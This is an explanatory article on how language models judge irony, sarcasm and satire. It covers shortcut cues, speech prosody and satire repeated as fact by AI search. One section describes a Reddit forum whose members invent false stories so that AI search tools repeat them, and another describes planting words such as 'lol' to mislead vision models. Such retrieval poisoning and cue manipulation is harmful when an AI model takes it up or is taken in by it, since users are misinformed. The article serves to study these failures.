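The models also had to give all five ratings in one reply, with irony first and no explanations. Because a model writes its reply in order, it had to rate irony before writing anything about what Amy wanted, unless it reasoned beforehand. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek did no better with reasoning. Asking each question in a separate chat would show how much the order mattered.

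The instructions also didn't define "irony". They asked for the probability that the remark "constitutes irony or sarcasm", which points to verbal irony. But if a singer lies by calling a disaster superb, to the one man who might dismiss her for it, many people would call the situation ironic. *Understanding ironic utterances* (Wen and Tian, 2025) reports that both GPT-4o and people scored perfectly on such situational irony but had difficulty with verbal irony.

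People may also have interpreted "irony" broadly. They saw it in 38% of the 60 non-ironic stories. Few people can have seen irony in the 20 stories with long applause, so they probably called about half of the other 40 ironic. The models did this more often, but the difference is smaller than the word "decoupling" suggests.

The children in the lie-or-joke task could answer "lying", but Guo and colleagues gave the models no such option. The models still answered that Amy didn't believe her own words and that she wanted the director to believe them, which is practically the definition of a lie. Their mistake was to classify such a remark as ironic. A fairer test would ask whether Amy was sincere, mistaken, lying or being ironic. If a model still chose "ironic" for the explicit lies, the question's wording would be a much less plausible explanation for the error.

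Guo and colleagues acknowledge that ten stories in one language can't establish how models handle irony in general. Language may matter even when stories are carefully translated. *Pragmatic Reasoning for Irony Detection With Large Language Models* (Berg, Pilán and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment on children's understanding of irony. Models largely recognised the irony but did worse in Norwegian than in English, which Berg and colleagues attribute to problems with translation.

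The experiment is good evidence that these models' irony ratings depended mostly on the clash, and much weaker evidence that the models couldn't work out the speaker's intent. Either problem would cause the same false alarms in a detector meant to separate jokes from lies, but the remedies differ, because a model that can already infer what Amy wants may only need a better question.

### Taking the story away

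Researchers can also test whether a model uses a speaker's beliefs by removing information about them. In *What Do You Mean?*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tested models on verbal irony and on indirect speech acts, such as requests phrased as questions, in stories that varied what the characters believed. Lenci's lecture slides on their joint work, *I don't Believe they Reason about Beliefs* (2024), describe controls in which each model answered the same question with no story and with a neutral story that contained no relevant information about beliefs. If the model interprets the remark the same way each time, its answer can't depend on what the speaker believes.

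The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 360 people took a version of the test for comparison. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that models sometimes recover what a speaker means, but not by reasoning about beliefs. Lenci points out that a model can learn the conventional non-literal meaning of a phrase like "Could you pass me the salt?" without considering the speaker's mind.

This explanation works better for stock phrases than for "superb". In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the models' irony ratings for the same remark rose steeply as the performance got worse, so the models were using the story. They relied more on what it said about the singing than on what it said about the director. Lombardi and Lenci's irony items also included hyperbole and rhetorical questions, and the models they tested are several generations old.

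In a later paper, *ToM in LLM is not ToM, but a Pragmatic Effect* (2026), Lombardi and Lenci trained a small model, LLaMA 3 8B, on pragmatic tasks. Its scores on theory-of-mind tests rose substantially, although the training included no explicit instruction about beliefs. As the title suggests, the tests may partly measure skill with language. But one would also expect this result if a model has to learn something about beliefs to interpret remarks well.

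Higher scores alone can't show whether a model uses the speaker's intent to judge irony. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) notes that checking whether models and people give the same answers is only one way to ask whether a model "has" theory of mind. Even matched stories show only which information changes a model's answer, not how the model used that information.

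### Newer models and hidden insults

The closest test of late-2026 models concerns mock politeness, which overlaps with sarcasm. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) draws on *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rivalry among an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within a few days. Everyone knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child may not be his. The Empress understands the insult, but another consort takes it for praise.

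A scene like this tests more than the singers' story does, because several listeners understand the same remark differently. Kang and colleagues asked models to choose the speaker's real intent from four options and to choose what a particular listener privately concluded. The models also had to describe each listener's reaction in their own words and classify remarks as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude.

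| Model | Speaker's intent | One listener's conclusion | Every listener's reaction | Type of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2% | 79.6% | 58.4% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5% | 78.8% | 53.3% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3% | 51.7% | 49.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 63.2% |

GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5, so the results of Guo and colleagues may already be out of date. GPT-6 Astra was better at classifying politeness than at identifying intent, whereas Guo and colleagues' models were better on intent than on irony. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the politeness question has three options instead of four and "lie" isn't one of them. A model can therefore do well on it without distinguishing hidden insults from hidden deceit.

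More reasoning helped some models but not others. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score rose from 58.4% with reasoning off to 68.4% at the highest reasoning setting, while Qwen3.8-Max did best with reasoning off.

The answers come mainly from one analyst's video commentary on the drama, with support from a podcast or the original novel for about two thirds of the questions. A model's answer might therefore differ from the analyst's and still be reasonable. A model might also do well because its training data included text about the drama. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names in 508 questions but kept the dialogue and relationships the same, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. New names should hardly affect someone who understood the scene from the dialogue.

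Kang and colleagues also checked how often models answered every question about a remark correctly. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open model, averaged 65.5% on the multiple-choice questions about each remark, but answered all of them correctly for only 42.9% of the remarks. If each remark had two questions and the answers were independent, it would be expected to get both right 43% of the time (0.655 × 0.655). Remarks with three questions would lower that figure, so the answers may have been somewhat related. Even so, Kimi often identified what a speaker intended but not how a listener took it, or the reverse.

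## What happens to sarcasm scores when surface cues are changed

Qwen3.8-Max did worse when Kang and colleagues renamed the characters in their palace drama, although every insult stayed the same. The original names had apparently served as a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset but isn't what makes it right. Models tend to pick up such features in training, which rewards a right answer equally however the model reached it. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

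Canned laughter can give away sarcasm in sitcoms, because whoever added it already knew which lines were jokes. In MUStARD++, a collection of 1,202 sitcom lines, laughter often follows sarcastic lines but rarely follows the others. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, removed the laughter by ending each clip at its last spoken word. A speech model's accuracy fell from 78.33% to 63.03%, and its F1 from 73.47 to 43.59. If that F1 is for the sarcastic lines, which make up half the collection, the model found about 60% of them with the laughter and under 30% without it.

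Wang and colleagues found two more shortcuts in the same collection. Some characters, such as Sheldon in *The Big Bang Theory*, are sarcastic much more often than others, so a model can score higher just by using the speaker's identity. The collection also labels each speaker's apparent and underlying emotions, which differ in 99% of the sarcastic lines and 5.3% of the rest. A gap between the two emotions is close to what sarcasm is, so it isn't a misleading cue, but lines outside the dataset don't come with these labels.

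### Two tests for shortcuts

Researchers can test for shortcuts in two ways. One is to change an item's meaning while keeping everything else as similar as possible, as in matched stories, and see whether the model's answer changes. The other is to change only the surface, as Kang and colleagues did with the names, and see whether the answer stays the same.

A model has to keep its answer when an edit changes only surface cues, and change its answer when an edit changes the meaning. Both tests are needed because a model that always answers "sarcastic" would pass the first, and one that changes its answer after every edit would pass the second.

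Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) ran both tests on captioned images in *PragMatch*. They took 1,000 images that people had posted on social media with sarcastic captions, and gave each image two more captions. One was a literal description of the image, written by a language model. The other was a literal description of a different but similar-looking image, so it clashed with the original image by accident. A model that treats every clash as sarcasm will label this third caption sarcastic too.

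The main score is paired accuracy. A model gets credit for an image only if it calls the original caption sarcastic and the mismatched one not sarcastic. Random guessing on each caption would score about 25%, and always answering "no" would score 0%, although half the answers would be right.

The researchers also calculated AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is based on how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" rather than on its final answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sarcastic caption gets a higher "yes" score than a randomly chosen mismatched one. At 50%, the model does no better than chance at telling them apart, and at 100% it ranks every sarcastic caption above every mismatched one.

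| | Sarcastic captions right | Mismatched captions right | Literal captions right | Paired accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 13.4% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5% | 85.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.9% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 73.9% | 93.5% |
| People | 71.5% | 100% | 93.5% | 71.5% | – |

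Qwen2.5-VL-7B could score 90.0% on AUROC but only 13.4% on paired accuracy because it hardly ever answered "yes". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 20% for a sarcastic caption and 1% for a mismatched one. It has ranked them correctly, but both probabilities are below 50%, so it answers "no" to both. If it did this for every image, its AUROC would be 100% and its paired accuracy 0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's bias in signal detection theory, *c*, comes to about 1.8, which is a strong tendency to answer "no". GPT-5 had the opposite bias on Guo and colleagues' stories.

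The human scores come from two annotators, who judged 400 pairs of images and captions. They never mistook an accidental mismatch for sarcasm, but they missed more than a quarter of the sarcastic captions. They scored 85.8% on single captions and 71.5% on pairs. Qwen3-VL-32B scored about the same on pairs. It found more of the sarcastic captions, but it also labeled about one in seven of the accidentally mismatched captions as sarcastic.

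### The benchmark has a shortcut of its own

People wrote the sarcastic captions and language models wrote the rest. The models' captions simply describe the picture, as in "A man wearing a suit and tie", which people rarely do when they post a photograph, so a caption's style is nearly enough to tell whether it is sarcastic. Mukhametsharip and colleagues checked this by training a small text classifier on the captions without the pictures. It got 99.6% of single captions and 99.3% of pairs right.

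The high AUROC figures may therefore mean only that the models rated social media posts as more sarcastic than machine-written descriptions. The vision models hadn't trained on this benchmark, so they didn't necessarily use the same clue as the classifier. But three of the four smaller models that the researchers tested first did better without the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's paired accuracy rose from 13.4% to 55.3%. The researchers also changed the question from whether the caption was sarcastic "with respect to the image" to whether the text was sarcastic, which may have made the models more likely to answer yes. Qwen3-VL-32B did worse without the picture (53.8%, against 73.9% with it), so it was evidently using the picture.

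### Adding "lol"

The second test avoids this problem because it compares each caption with an edited copy of itself. Mukhametsharip and colleagues added three kinds of cue to the mismatched captions: words such as "lol" or "ironic"; features of style, such as hashtags, capitals and exclamation marks; and a false claim that visible text in the image reads "Yeah, right." The right answer was still "not sarcastic". The table shows how often the models gave it:

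| | No cue | Words | Style | Claimed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3% | 78.9% | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.9% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 9.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70.1% | 11.9% | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 23.9% | 84.2% | 63.5% |

Qwen3-VL-32B matched people on the original pairs, but a word like "lol" usually made it treat an accidental mismatch as sarcasm. Hashtags and capitals hardly affected it. *Commander-GPT* (2025) describes an older language-model method that did tend to take hashtags as markers of sarcasm.

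Adding "lol" may change more than the surface, since people use it to show that they are joking. Three annotators judged that the edit left the right answer unchanged in 94% of 150 edited captions. But they were judging the edit, and someone who had never seen the original caption might well take a wrong description followed by "lol" as a joke. The false claim about visible text also changes more than style, because the claim, if taken as true, gives some reason to suspect sarcasm. Mukhametsharip and colleagues acknowledge that this cue tests whether a model checks the picture.

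Removing cues from the sarcastic captions lowered the score much less. Qwen3-VL-32B still recognised about 86% of them without their hashtags and similar features, compared with 87.4% before. Only 19 captions contained words like "lol", too few to say much about the effect of removing those. So the model doesn't seem to depend on the cues, but they can outweigh whatever else it uses.

In one version of the test, the models had to describe the picture and the text, explain what the two meant together, and state the author's intended message before answering. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on mismatched captions fell from 86.3% to 14.3%, and its paired accuracy fell to 11.9%. Nobody had intended those captions for those pictures, so a model required to state the author's message may invent one, and sarcasm is a convenient way to explain why a caption doesn't fit. Prompting a model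 to consider speaker intent can evidently cause false alarms as well as prevent them.

### Pitch and pauses

Spoken sarcasm gives a model more to go on, including cues that have nothing to do with the words. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni, on MUStARD++ and on MCSD, a collection of Chinese stand-up comedy. They used software to reduce the audience laughter and then gave the models each line in five ways:

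| Condition | Transcript | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes | None |
| Speech only | No | Full voice |
| Prosody only | No | Filtered voice |
| Text and speech | Yes | Full voice |
| Text and prosody | Yes | Filtered voice |

Prosody is the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. The filter removed sound above 300 hertz, so a listener could follow the speaker's pitch and pauses but couldn't make out the words, like hearing a conversation through a wall.

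Adding the full voice to the transcript made Qwen3-Omni more likely to answer "sarcastic". In English, false alarms rose by 9.8% of all lines, while misses fell by 7.5%. In Mandarin, false alarms rose by 8.6% and misses fell by 9.7%. The drop in misses means that the model detected more real sarcasm, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that sound adds false alarms without improving detection. The English figures do imply that accuracy fell by 2.3 points, even though F1 rose by 2.7. The smaller model's English errors barely changed.

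When the model also had the transcript, the filtered voice had much the same effect as the full one, so pitch and rhythm probably caused most of the false alarms. Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning suggests that it treats a clash between words and voice as a sign of sarcasm. It labeled the sincere line "You had no relationship!!" sarcastic because the delivery sounded playful and the words were serious. This reasoning isn't conclusive evidence, because models sometimes justify an answer with a mocking tone or an eye roll that isn't in the recording, as *SarcasmReasoner* points out.

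Chen and colleagues then measured 66 features of the recordings to find out how sarcasm sounds in each collection, and whether the models' false alarms sounded like it:

| | Sarcastic lines, compared with sincere ones | False alarms, compared with sincere lines that the models got right |
|---|---|---|
| English sitcoms | Louder peaks, lower pitch, longer | Higher peaks and a wider range of pitch, more pauses |
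| Mandarin stand-up | More pausing in total, longer, more rises and falls in pitch | Higher average pitch, longer and less regular pauses |

In English, the models associated sarcasm with higher pitch, which was the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues call this a stereotype of expressive speech. However, the sincere lines that the models misclassified as sarcastic differed from the other sincere lines by only about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Studies of English also disagree about whether sarcastic speakers lower or raise their pitch, so a model that associates sarcasm with high pitch may have learned a pattern that exists outside sitcoms.

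The researchers tested whether pitch and pauses caused the errors by editing sincere lines that the models had judged correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8% (about one and a half semitones) and lengthened the pauses (by about half in English), but kept the words the same. The models then called 34% to 61% of the English lines and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin lines sarcastic. The highest figure came from Qwen3-Omni when it was given a transcript and a filtered voice, a combination that doesn't occur in ordinary conversation.

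These rates probably overstate the effect. The researchers edited only lines that the models had got right, so any disturbance, including distortion from the editing, could only add errors. They also made the opposite edit to lines that had caused false alarms, and between 30% and 56% of the answers became correct. That figure has the same problem, since every answer started out wrong and could only improve. Comparing both results with the effect of an irrelevant edit, such as a slight change in loudness, would show how much of the effect comes from pitch and pauses.

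Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google, made the same kind of error. Adding the voice to the transcript raised its false alarms by 13.2 percentage points in English, a bigger rise than Qwen3-Omni's, and by 4.6 in Mandarin, a smaller one. The edits that Chen and colleagues had designed around the Qwen models' mistakes misled it less often, changing between 4.7% and 17.1% of its correct answers. Edits based on Gemini's own mistakes worked better, adding 21 points to the rate of changed answers for English speech without a transcript. Gemini associated somewhat different sounds with sarcasm than the Qwen models did.

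### People listen for cues as well

Nobody played the edited recordings to people, so it isn't clear that people would have done better. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer duration and altered pitch made English listeners rate remarks as more sarcastic.

*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (Li, Nayak and Coler, 2026) compares sarcasm ratings from people and a model, Qwen3-Omni. A speech synthesiser read 24 short, neutral sentences in all eight combinations of fast or slow speed, lively or flat pitch, and loud or soft volume. Without any context, 66 people and the model rated how sarcastic each version sounded. People rated the loud versions about 0.3 points higher than the soft ones on a five-point scale, while speed and pitch made no significant difference. Qwen3-Omni rated the slow versions about 0.3 points higher than the fast ones and showed no reliable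 response to pitch or volume.

Both choices are reasonable, because the sitcom actors were louder and took longer when they were sarcastic. Li and colleagues' sentences had no right answer, so neither the people nor the model could be wrong about the speaker. The people also agreed very little with one another, and many were not native speakers of English. A tenor who hears a drawl in "superb" should take it into account, but relying on it becomes a failure if he believes it over everything he knows about the evening.

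### Sarcasm written by machines

A language model can write thousands of sarcastic examples in an afternoon, much faster than people can collect real ones. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models were nearly perfect on generated examples but no better than chance on sarcasm from people. The researchers examined the models' internal states, intervened in them, and concluded that the models were picking up statistical signatures of generated text. Such text tends to be more predictable from word to word than human writing.

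Predictability can help a detector only if it differs between sarcastic and sincere examples. That would happen if a generator reused the same few sarcastic phrases, or if different writers produced the two kinds of example, as in *PragMatch*. Not every model falls to chance on every collection of human sarcasm, since GPT-4o did far better than chance on the SemEval tweets with Lee and colleagues' prompts. But a high score on generated sarcasm is poor evidence that a model will recognise sarcasm written by people.

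### Training on one collection and testing on another

A shortcut often works in only one dataset, so another way to look for it is to train a detector on one collection and test it on a second. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, did this with the network XLM-RoBERTa, focusing on text length. The clearest case concerns fake news in Urdu. In the training collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In the second collection, both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 words, and the network labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although half were real.

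The network hardly relied on article length, although length is a plausible cue. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words at most, F1 on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. A more informative test would be to take the network trained on the shortened articles and test it on the second collection.

The evidence about length in sarcasm is weaker still. Haroon used the SemEval tweets and a set of posts from online debates. A network trained on the debates scored 0.642 on the tweets, which Haroon compares with its 0.788 on other debate posts. A fairer comparison is a network trained on the tweets themselves, which scored only 0.688, so most of what the first network had learned seems to have carried over. For a network trained on the tweets and tested on the debates, Haroon reports a score of 0.004 and attributes it to the greater length of the debate posts.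 That figure is unreliable, because Haroon also writes that a technical error prevented the run from being completed, and a network that gave every post the same label would get a macro-F1 of about 0.33. Ironic and other tweets also had almost the same average length, so the network could hardly have learned from them that length indicates irony.

A poor result on a second collection doesn't prove that a detector learned a shortcut, because the second collection may contain a different kind of sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, trained three kinds of network on four collections and found that most did badly on the collections they hadn't seen. They attribute this largely to real differences in the sarcasm, which is aggressive in online debates, often self-mocking on social media, and teasing between friends in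 sitcoms. *ProSarc* (2026), a detector that uses only sound, had an F1 of 75.3 on sitcoms and 62.9 on spontaneous speech, perhaps because actors make their sarcasm easier to hear.

Good transfer between collections is also hard to interpret. In the *SarcasmReasoner* experiments, training a small model on English sitcoms raised its macro-F1 on Chinese stand-up from 52.2 to 59.7, and training it on the stand-up raised its score on the sitcoms from 54.6 to 63.7. These gains were roughly half of those from training on the matching collection. The model may have learned something general about sarcasm, or it may have relied on audience laughter, which occurs in both collections and sounds much the same in each.

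### What about the strongest models?

The strongest models in the picture and speech experiments were Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3 Flash, and neither is close to the best available in late 2026. Paired accuracy rose from 13.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 73.9% with Qwen3-VL-32B, so the low scores of small models don't reliably predict how larger ones will perform. Planted words still misled Qwen3-VL-32B despite its good score, and it is unknown whether they would mislead GPT-6 Astra. The experiment with the renamed palace drama used a much newer model, Qwen3.8-Max, but it tested familiarity with a famous story, not cues such as "lol" or a raised voice.

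The singers' story could be used for a better test. Guo and colleagues put quotation marks around "superb", but apparently only in stories where the remark was already ironic. They could add the same marks to the version in which Amy lies to the strict director. She still wants him to believe her, so a reader who goes by her intent should rate the remark no more ironic than before. People should rate the new version too, since the quotation marks might also mislead them.

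## Satire taken as fact by people and by AI systems

Adding "lol" to a serious text can make a model see a joke that isn't there. With satire, readers can miss the joke because the headline, the quoted expert and the flat tone all suggest that the writer means what she says. They have to rely on other cues, such as the absurdity of the story or the name of the publication.

An AI system that repeats satire as fact may have misread the author's intent, but there are two other possible explanations that don't involve misunderstanding what the author meant. The text may have given no hint of a joke, and the model may have failed to check whether the source was reliable. Or the search software that feeds the model may have removed the publication's name, the layout and the silliest passages before the text reached the model.

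### One small rock per day

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews to all its US users. These are short answers that a language model writes from web pages, which appear above the ordinary search results. Somebody soon asked "how many rocks should i eat". The answer, which Gruber (2024) reproduced, was that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend at least one small rock a day, because rocks contain minerals and vitamins that are important for digestion. It added that some people advise against pebbles, which can get stuck in the large intestine. A reporter who tried a similar question was told that "the right rocks" can be good for you, according to Fortune (2024).

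The geologists came from the Onion, an American satirical newspaper, but Google's software linked to ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a copy of the opening of the Onion's article. ResFrac, which makes geological software, had posted it because the geophysicist in the Onion's photograph was an adviser to the company. The copy linked to the full article, but its text apparently didn't name the Onion until May 2024, when ResFrac added a note welcoming "our AI visitors".

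A reader of the copy therefore had less to go on than a reader of the Onion, who would see the newspaper's name and a page of other ridiculous headlines. The copy still had plenty of jokes, though, and the answer left nearly all of them out:

| In ResFrac's copy | In the answer that Gruber reproduced |
|---|---|
| Berkeley geologists recommend at least one small rock a day | Kept |
| Rocks supply vitamins and minerals for digestive health | Kept |
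| The American diet is "severely lacking" in sediment | Left out |
| A rock can be anything from a handful of dust to a five-pound cobblestone | Left out |
| People who dislike the taste can hide rocks in ice cream | Left out |
| Several people went to hospital after trying to eat boulders | Left out |

The answer kept only an expert, a dose and a reason, which is roughly what sincere health advice consists of. A summariser would probably have dropped the ice cream anyway, because a two-sentence answer to "how many" has no room for it, so the omission doesn't show that the model missed the jokes. But anyone who read only the answer didn't see the best evidence that the Berkeley geologists were a joke.

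### Google's explanation

Google's blog post about these mistakes, *AI Overviews*, says that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously, which the company called a "data void". Google said its software "faithfully linked" to one of the few pages on the subject. It blamed sarcastic or trolling forum posts for other odd answers, such as one about using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

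The data void explains why the software found ResFrac's page, but not why the model repeated what was on it. A librarian who found only that page would report that it was a joke. Google seems to accept part of this, since it listed satirical content among the things it needed to interpret better. It also wrote that AI Overviews show only information that top web results back up, but that doesn't help here, because a web page did back up the advice about rocks.

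Google's remedies mostly kept the model away from such material. The company limited the use of satire, humour and forum posts, and tried to detect nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an AI answer. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) noted that AI Overviews were still switched off for the questions about rocks and glue in July 2025, more than a year later. Switching them off prevents a repeat of the embarrassing answers, but it doesn't show whether the model could now recognise the joke. A list of satirical websites would not have been enough either, because ResFrac's site would not have been on it.

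### A town full of roundabouts

The second case was much harder to spot. Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, published an April Fools' story in 2020 claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number and a quotation from a resident. He marked the story as a prank the same afternoon, but a larger news site had copied it by the next day and never took it down. He told the BBC (*Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*) that he searched for his old stories on 1 April 2025 and found an AI Overview saying that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A website for learner drivers had also used the story.

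Black's claim is plausible, since Cwmbran is a new town with a lot of roundabouts and some town must have the most. The only signs of a joke were the date and Black's own correction, and the copies of the story had lost both. A careful reader of one of those copies would have had no good reason to suspect a joke, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to read intent. A better system might have looked for the record at Guinness World Records, as a suspicious person would.

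An April Fools' story isn't quite satire either, since it needn't ridicule anyone. Its author wants readers to believe it for a while and then see through it. Black's readers learned that afternoon that the story was a joke, but readers of the copies never did.

Google's software has also mistaken fact for satire. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that AI Overviews had described DOGE, the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, as fictional or satirical. The agency shares its name with an internet meme about a dog, and many people had joked about it, so a model had many unserious pages to draw on. Treating anything odd as satire would have prevented the mistake about the rocks, but it would also have led to this one.

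### Jokes written for machines

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely reported that Donald Trump and J.D. Vance had both died of rabies. The story came from a Reddit forum, r/poisonai, whose members make up false stories for AI systems to repeat. They wrote that a rabid Vance bit Trump at Trump's request, because Trump thought it might give him superpowers. According to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI then published a story based on the forum's posts. DuckDuckGo's software apparently treated this as confirmation.

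This case blurs the usual distinction between irony and lying, because the forum's members expected one another to see that the story was false but expected AI systems to take it as fact. The AI systems were the part of Fowler's double audience that doesn't understand. To work out the members' intent, a model would have to recognize that they meant to deceive systems like it.

Checking the sources would also have been enough to catch the error. A second report adds evidence only if its writer didn't copy the first. The deaths of a president and vice-president would also make front pages worldwide, so the lack of such coverage was strong evidence against the story. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are small and cheap. The incident is therefore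 little evidence of what the best models of 2026 would do with the same pages.

A similar failure can occur without a joke. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a real company's fictional website and unreliable AI search answers misled an investigative reporter into thinking he had missed something important. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage company also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer, a taxi service and an obstetrician's office. Understanding irony would not have helped the reporter avoid the mistake, but calling those numbers might have.

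Jokes inside a text don't always stop a model from repeating it as fact. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and in early 2024 put it into two blog posts and two research papers on a website for unreviewed studies. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists clues including a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser", an acknowledgment of colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and a statement in at least one paper that it was entirely made up. By April 2024, answers from Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "relatively rare", and answers from Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

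Anyone who read the papers to the end would probably have noticed these clues. Some scientists cited the papers anyway, presumably without reading that far. Whether the models ignored the clues is less clear, because they may have picked up the name of the disease from the blog posts, or from a passage about symptoms that didn't mention the Starship Enterprise. A system that learns or retrieves text in pieces can separate a claim from the sentence that retracts it, much as the copies of Black's story did.

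### Do models discount bad sources?

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested source judgement more directly by giving models documents of very different quality. They had GPT-4o write about made-up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in seven styles: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fanfiction.net, and unattributed conspiracy writing. Each document came with a web address or other label for its supposed source. Because the agencies don't exist, a model could learn their budgets only from these documents.

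The models had three tasks:

1. **Ignore a bad source.** The model gets one untrustworthy document that answers a factual question, among 15 irrelevant ones. It should say that it doesn't know.
2. **Resolve a contradiction.** A good source and a bad one give slightly different figures. For example, an encyclopaedia entry gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion. The model should give the encyclopaedia's figure.
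3. **Write a summary.** The model gets a good source and a bad one, each with its own facts, and should use only those from the good one.

In every task the instructions warned the model to discard untrustworthy sources. The models included GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first task was the hardest, although it looks the easiest. Every model answered in more than 35% of the cases where it should have abstained, and most answered in nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. The models did much better when they also had a good source to prefer. Models that reasoned before answering did clearly better than those that didn't, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family.

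The models did worst on the first task, which resembles the data void in Google's explanation because the only document on the subject was unreliable. If the models in Google's search software behaved similarly, the lack of good pages about eating rocks would have made a mistake much more likely. But the model would still have been at fault, since it should have answered that it found no reliable information.

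All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately, but they did not consistently act on this. Guo and colleagues reported a similar gap in models that identified Amy's intent to mislead the director but still rated her remark ironic.

The test does not include a satirical news site. 4chan posts can be satirical, but the fan-fiction writer is neither lying nor being ironic, and she may well take real figures for her story from a newspaper. A model that repeats a budget from her story is relying on a poor source rather than missing a joke. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and since reasoning helped so much, later ones may do considerably better.

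Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested the models on 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a website that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, about something like the colour of a shirt. The models generally did worse on these than on the invented documents, perhaps because both articles read like news. Satire also reads like news, so it may cause the same difficulty.

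In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied a different kind of error, in which an answer makes claims that its cited sources don't support. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and checked 98,020 claims in the AI Overviews against the pages that Google cited. Of these claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. The cited websites were more credible, on average, than the other results on the first page.

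The audit suggests that sources are usually good, but it would not have caught the answer about rocks, whose main claim did appear on ResFrac's page. Checking an answer against its source can't show whether the source was serious. Trending searches are also the wrong place to look for a data void, because a subject many people search for usually has plenty of pages about it.

### Programs that look for satire

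If Google wants to limit satire in its answers, it needs a way to detect satire. Clint Burfoot and Timothy Baldwin made an early attempt in *Automatic Satire Detection* (2009). They trained a classifier on the words of 4,000 real news articles and 233 satirical ones, and added features for headlines, profanity and slang. They also had the program search the web for the names in each article, on the theory that satirists like to combine people and things that don't belong in the same story.

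That last feature, a crude clash detector, raised the classifier's F1 only from 0.784 to 0.798. With it, the classifier found 69 of the 100 satirical articles in the test set, up from 67.

Modern networks handle language better, but it isn't always clear what they have learned. *WISE* (2025) compares small pre-trained networks on 20,000 Reddit posts, half of them satire and half fake news, and the best classified just under 88% correctly. This is a more relevant test than separating satire from real news, because both kinds of post are untrue and a program can't succeed just by detecting falsehood. However, the labels come from the forum where each post appeared, so a program could score well by learning how people write on a particular forum, without learning anything about what they intended.

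Researchers usually label every article from the Onion as satire and every article from a newspaper as news, so a network may learn to recognise the Onion's house style. Robert McHardy, Heike Adel and Roman Klinger warned about this in 2019. They trained a network on German articles and penalised it for keeping information about which publication an article came from. It detected satire about as well as it did without the penalty. That suggests satirical articles have something in common besides their publisher, though what they share could still be a style.

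A classifier that relied on house style might have recognised the rocks story as satire, since ResFrac copied the Onion's words. But it would have missed Black's story, which he wrote to look like the rest of his local news.

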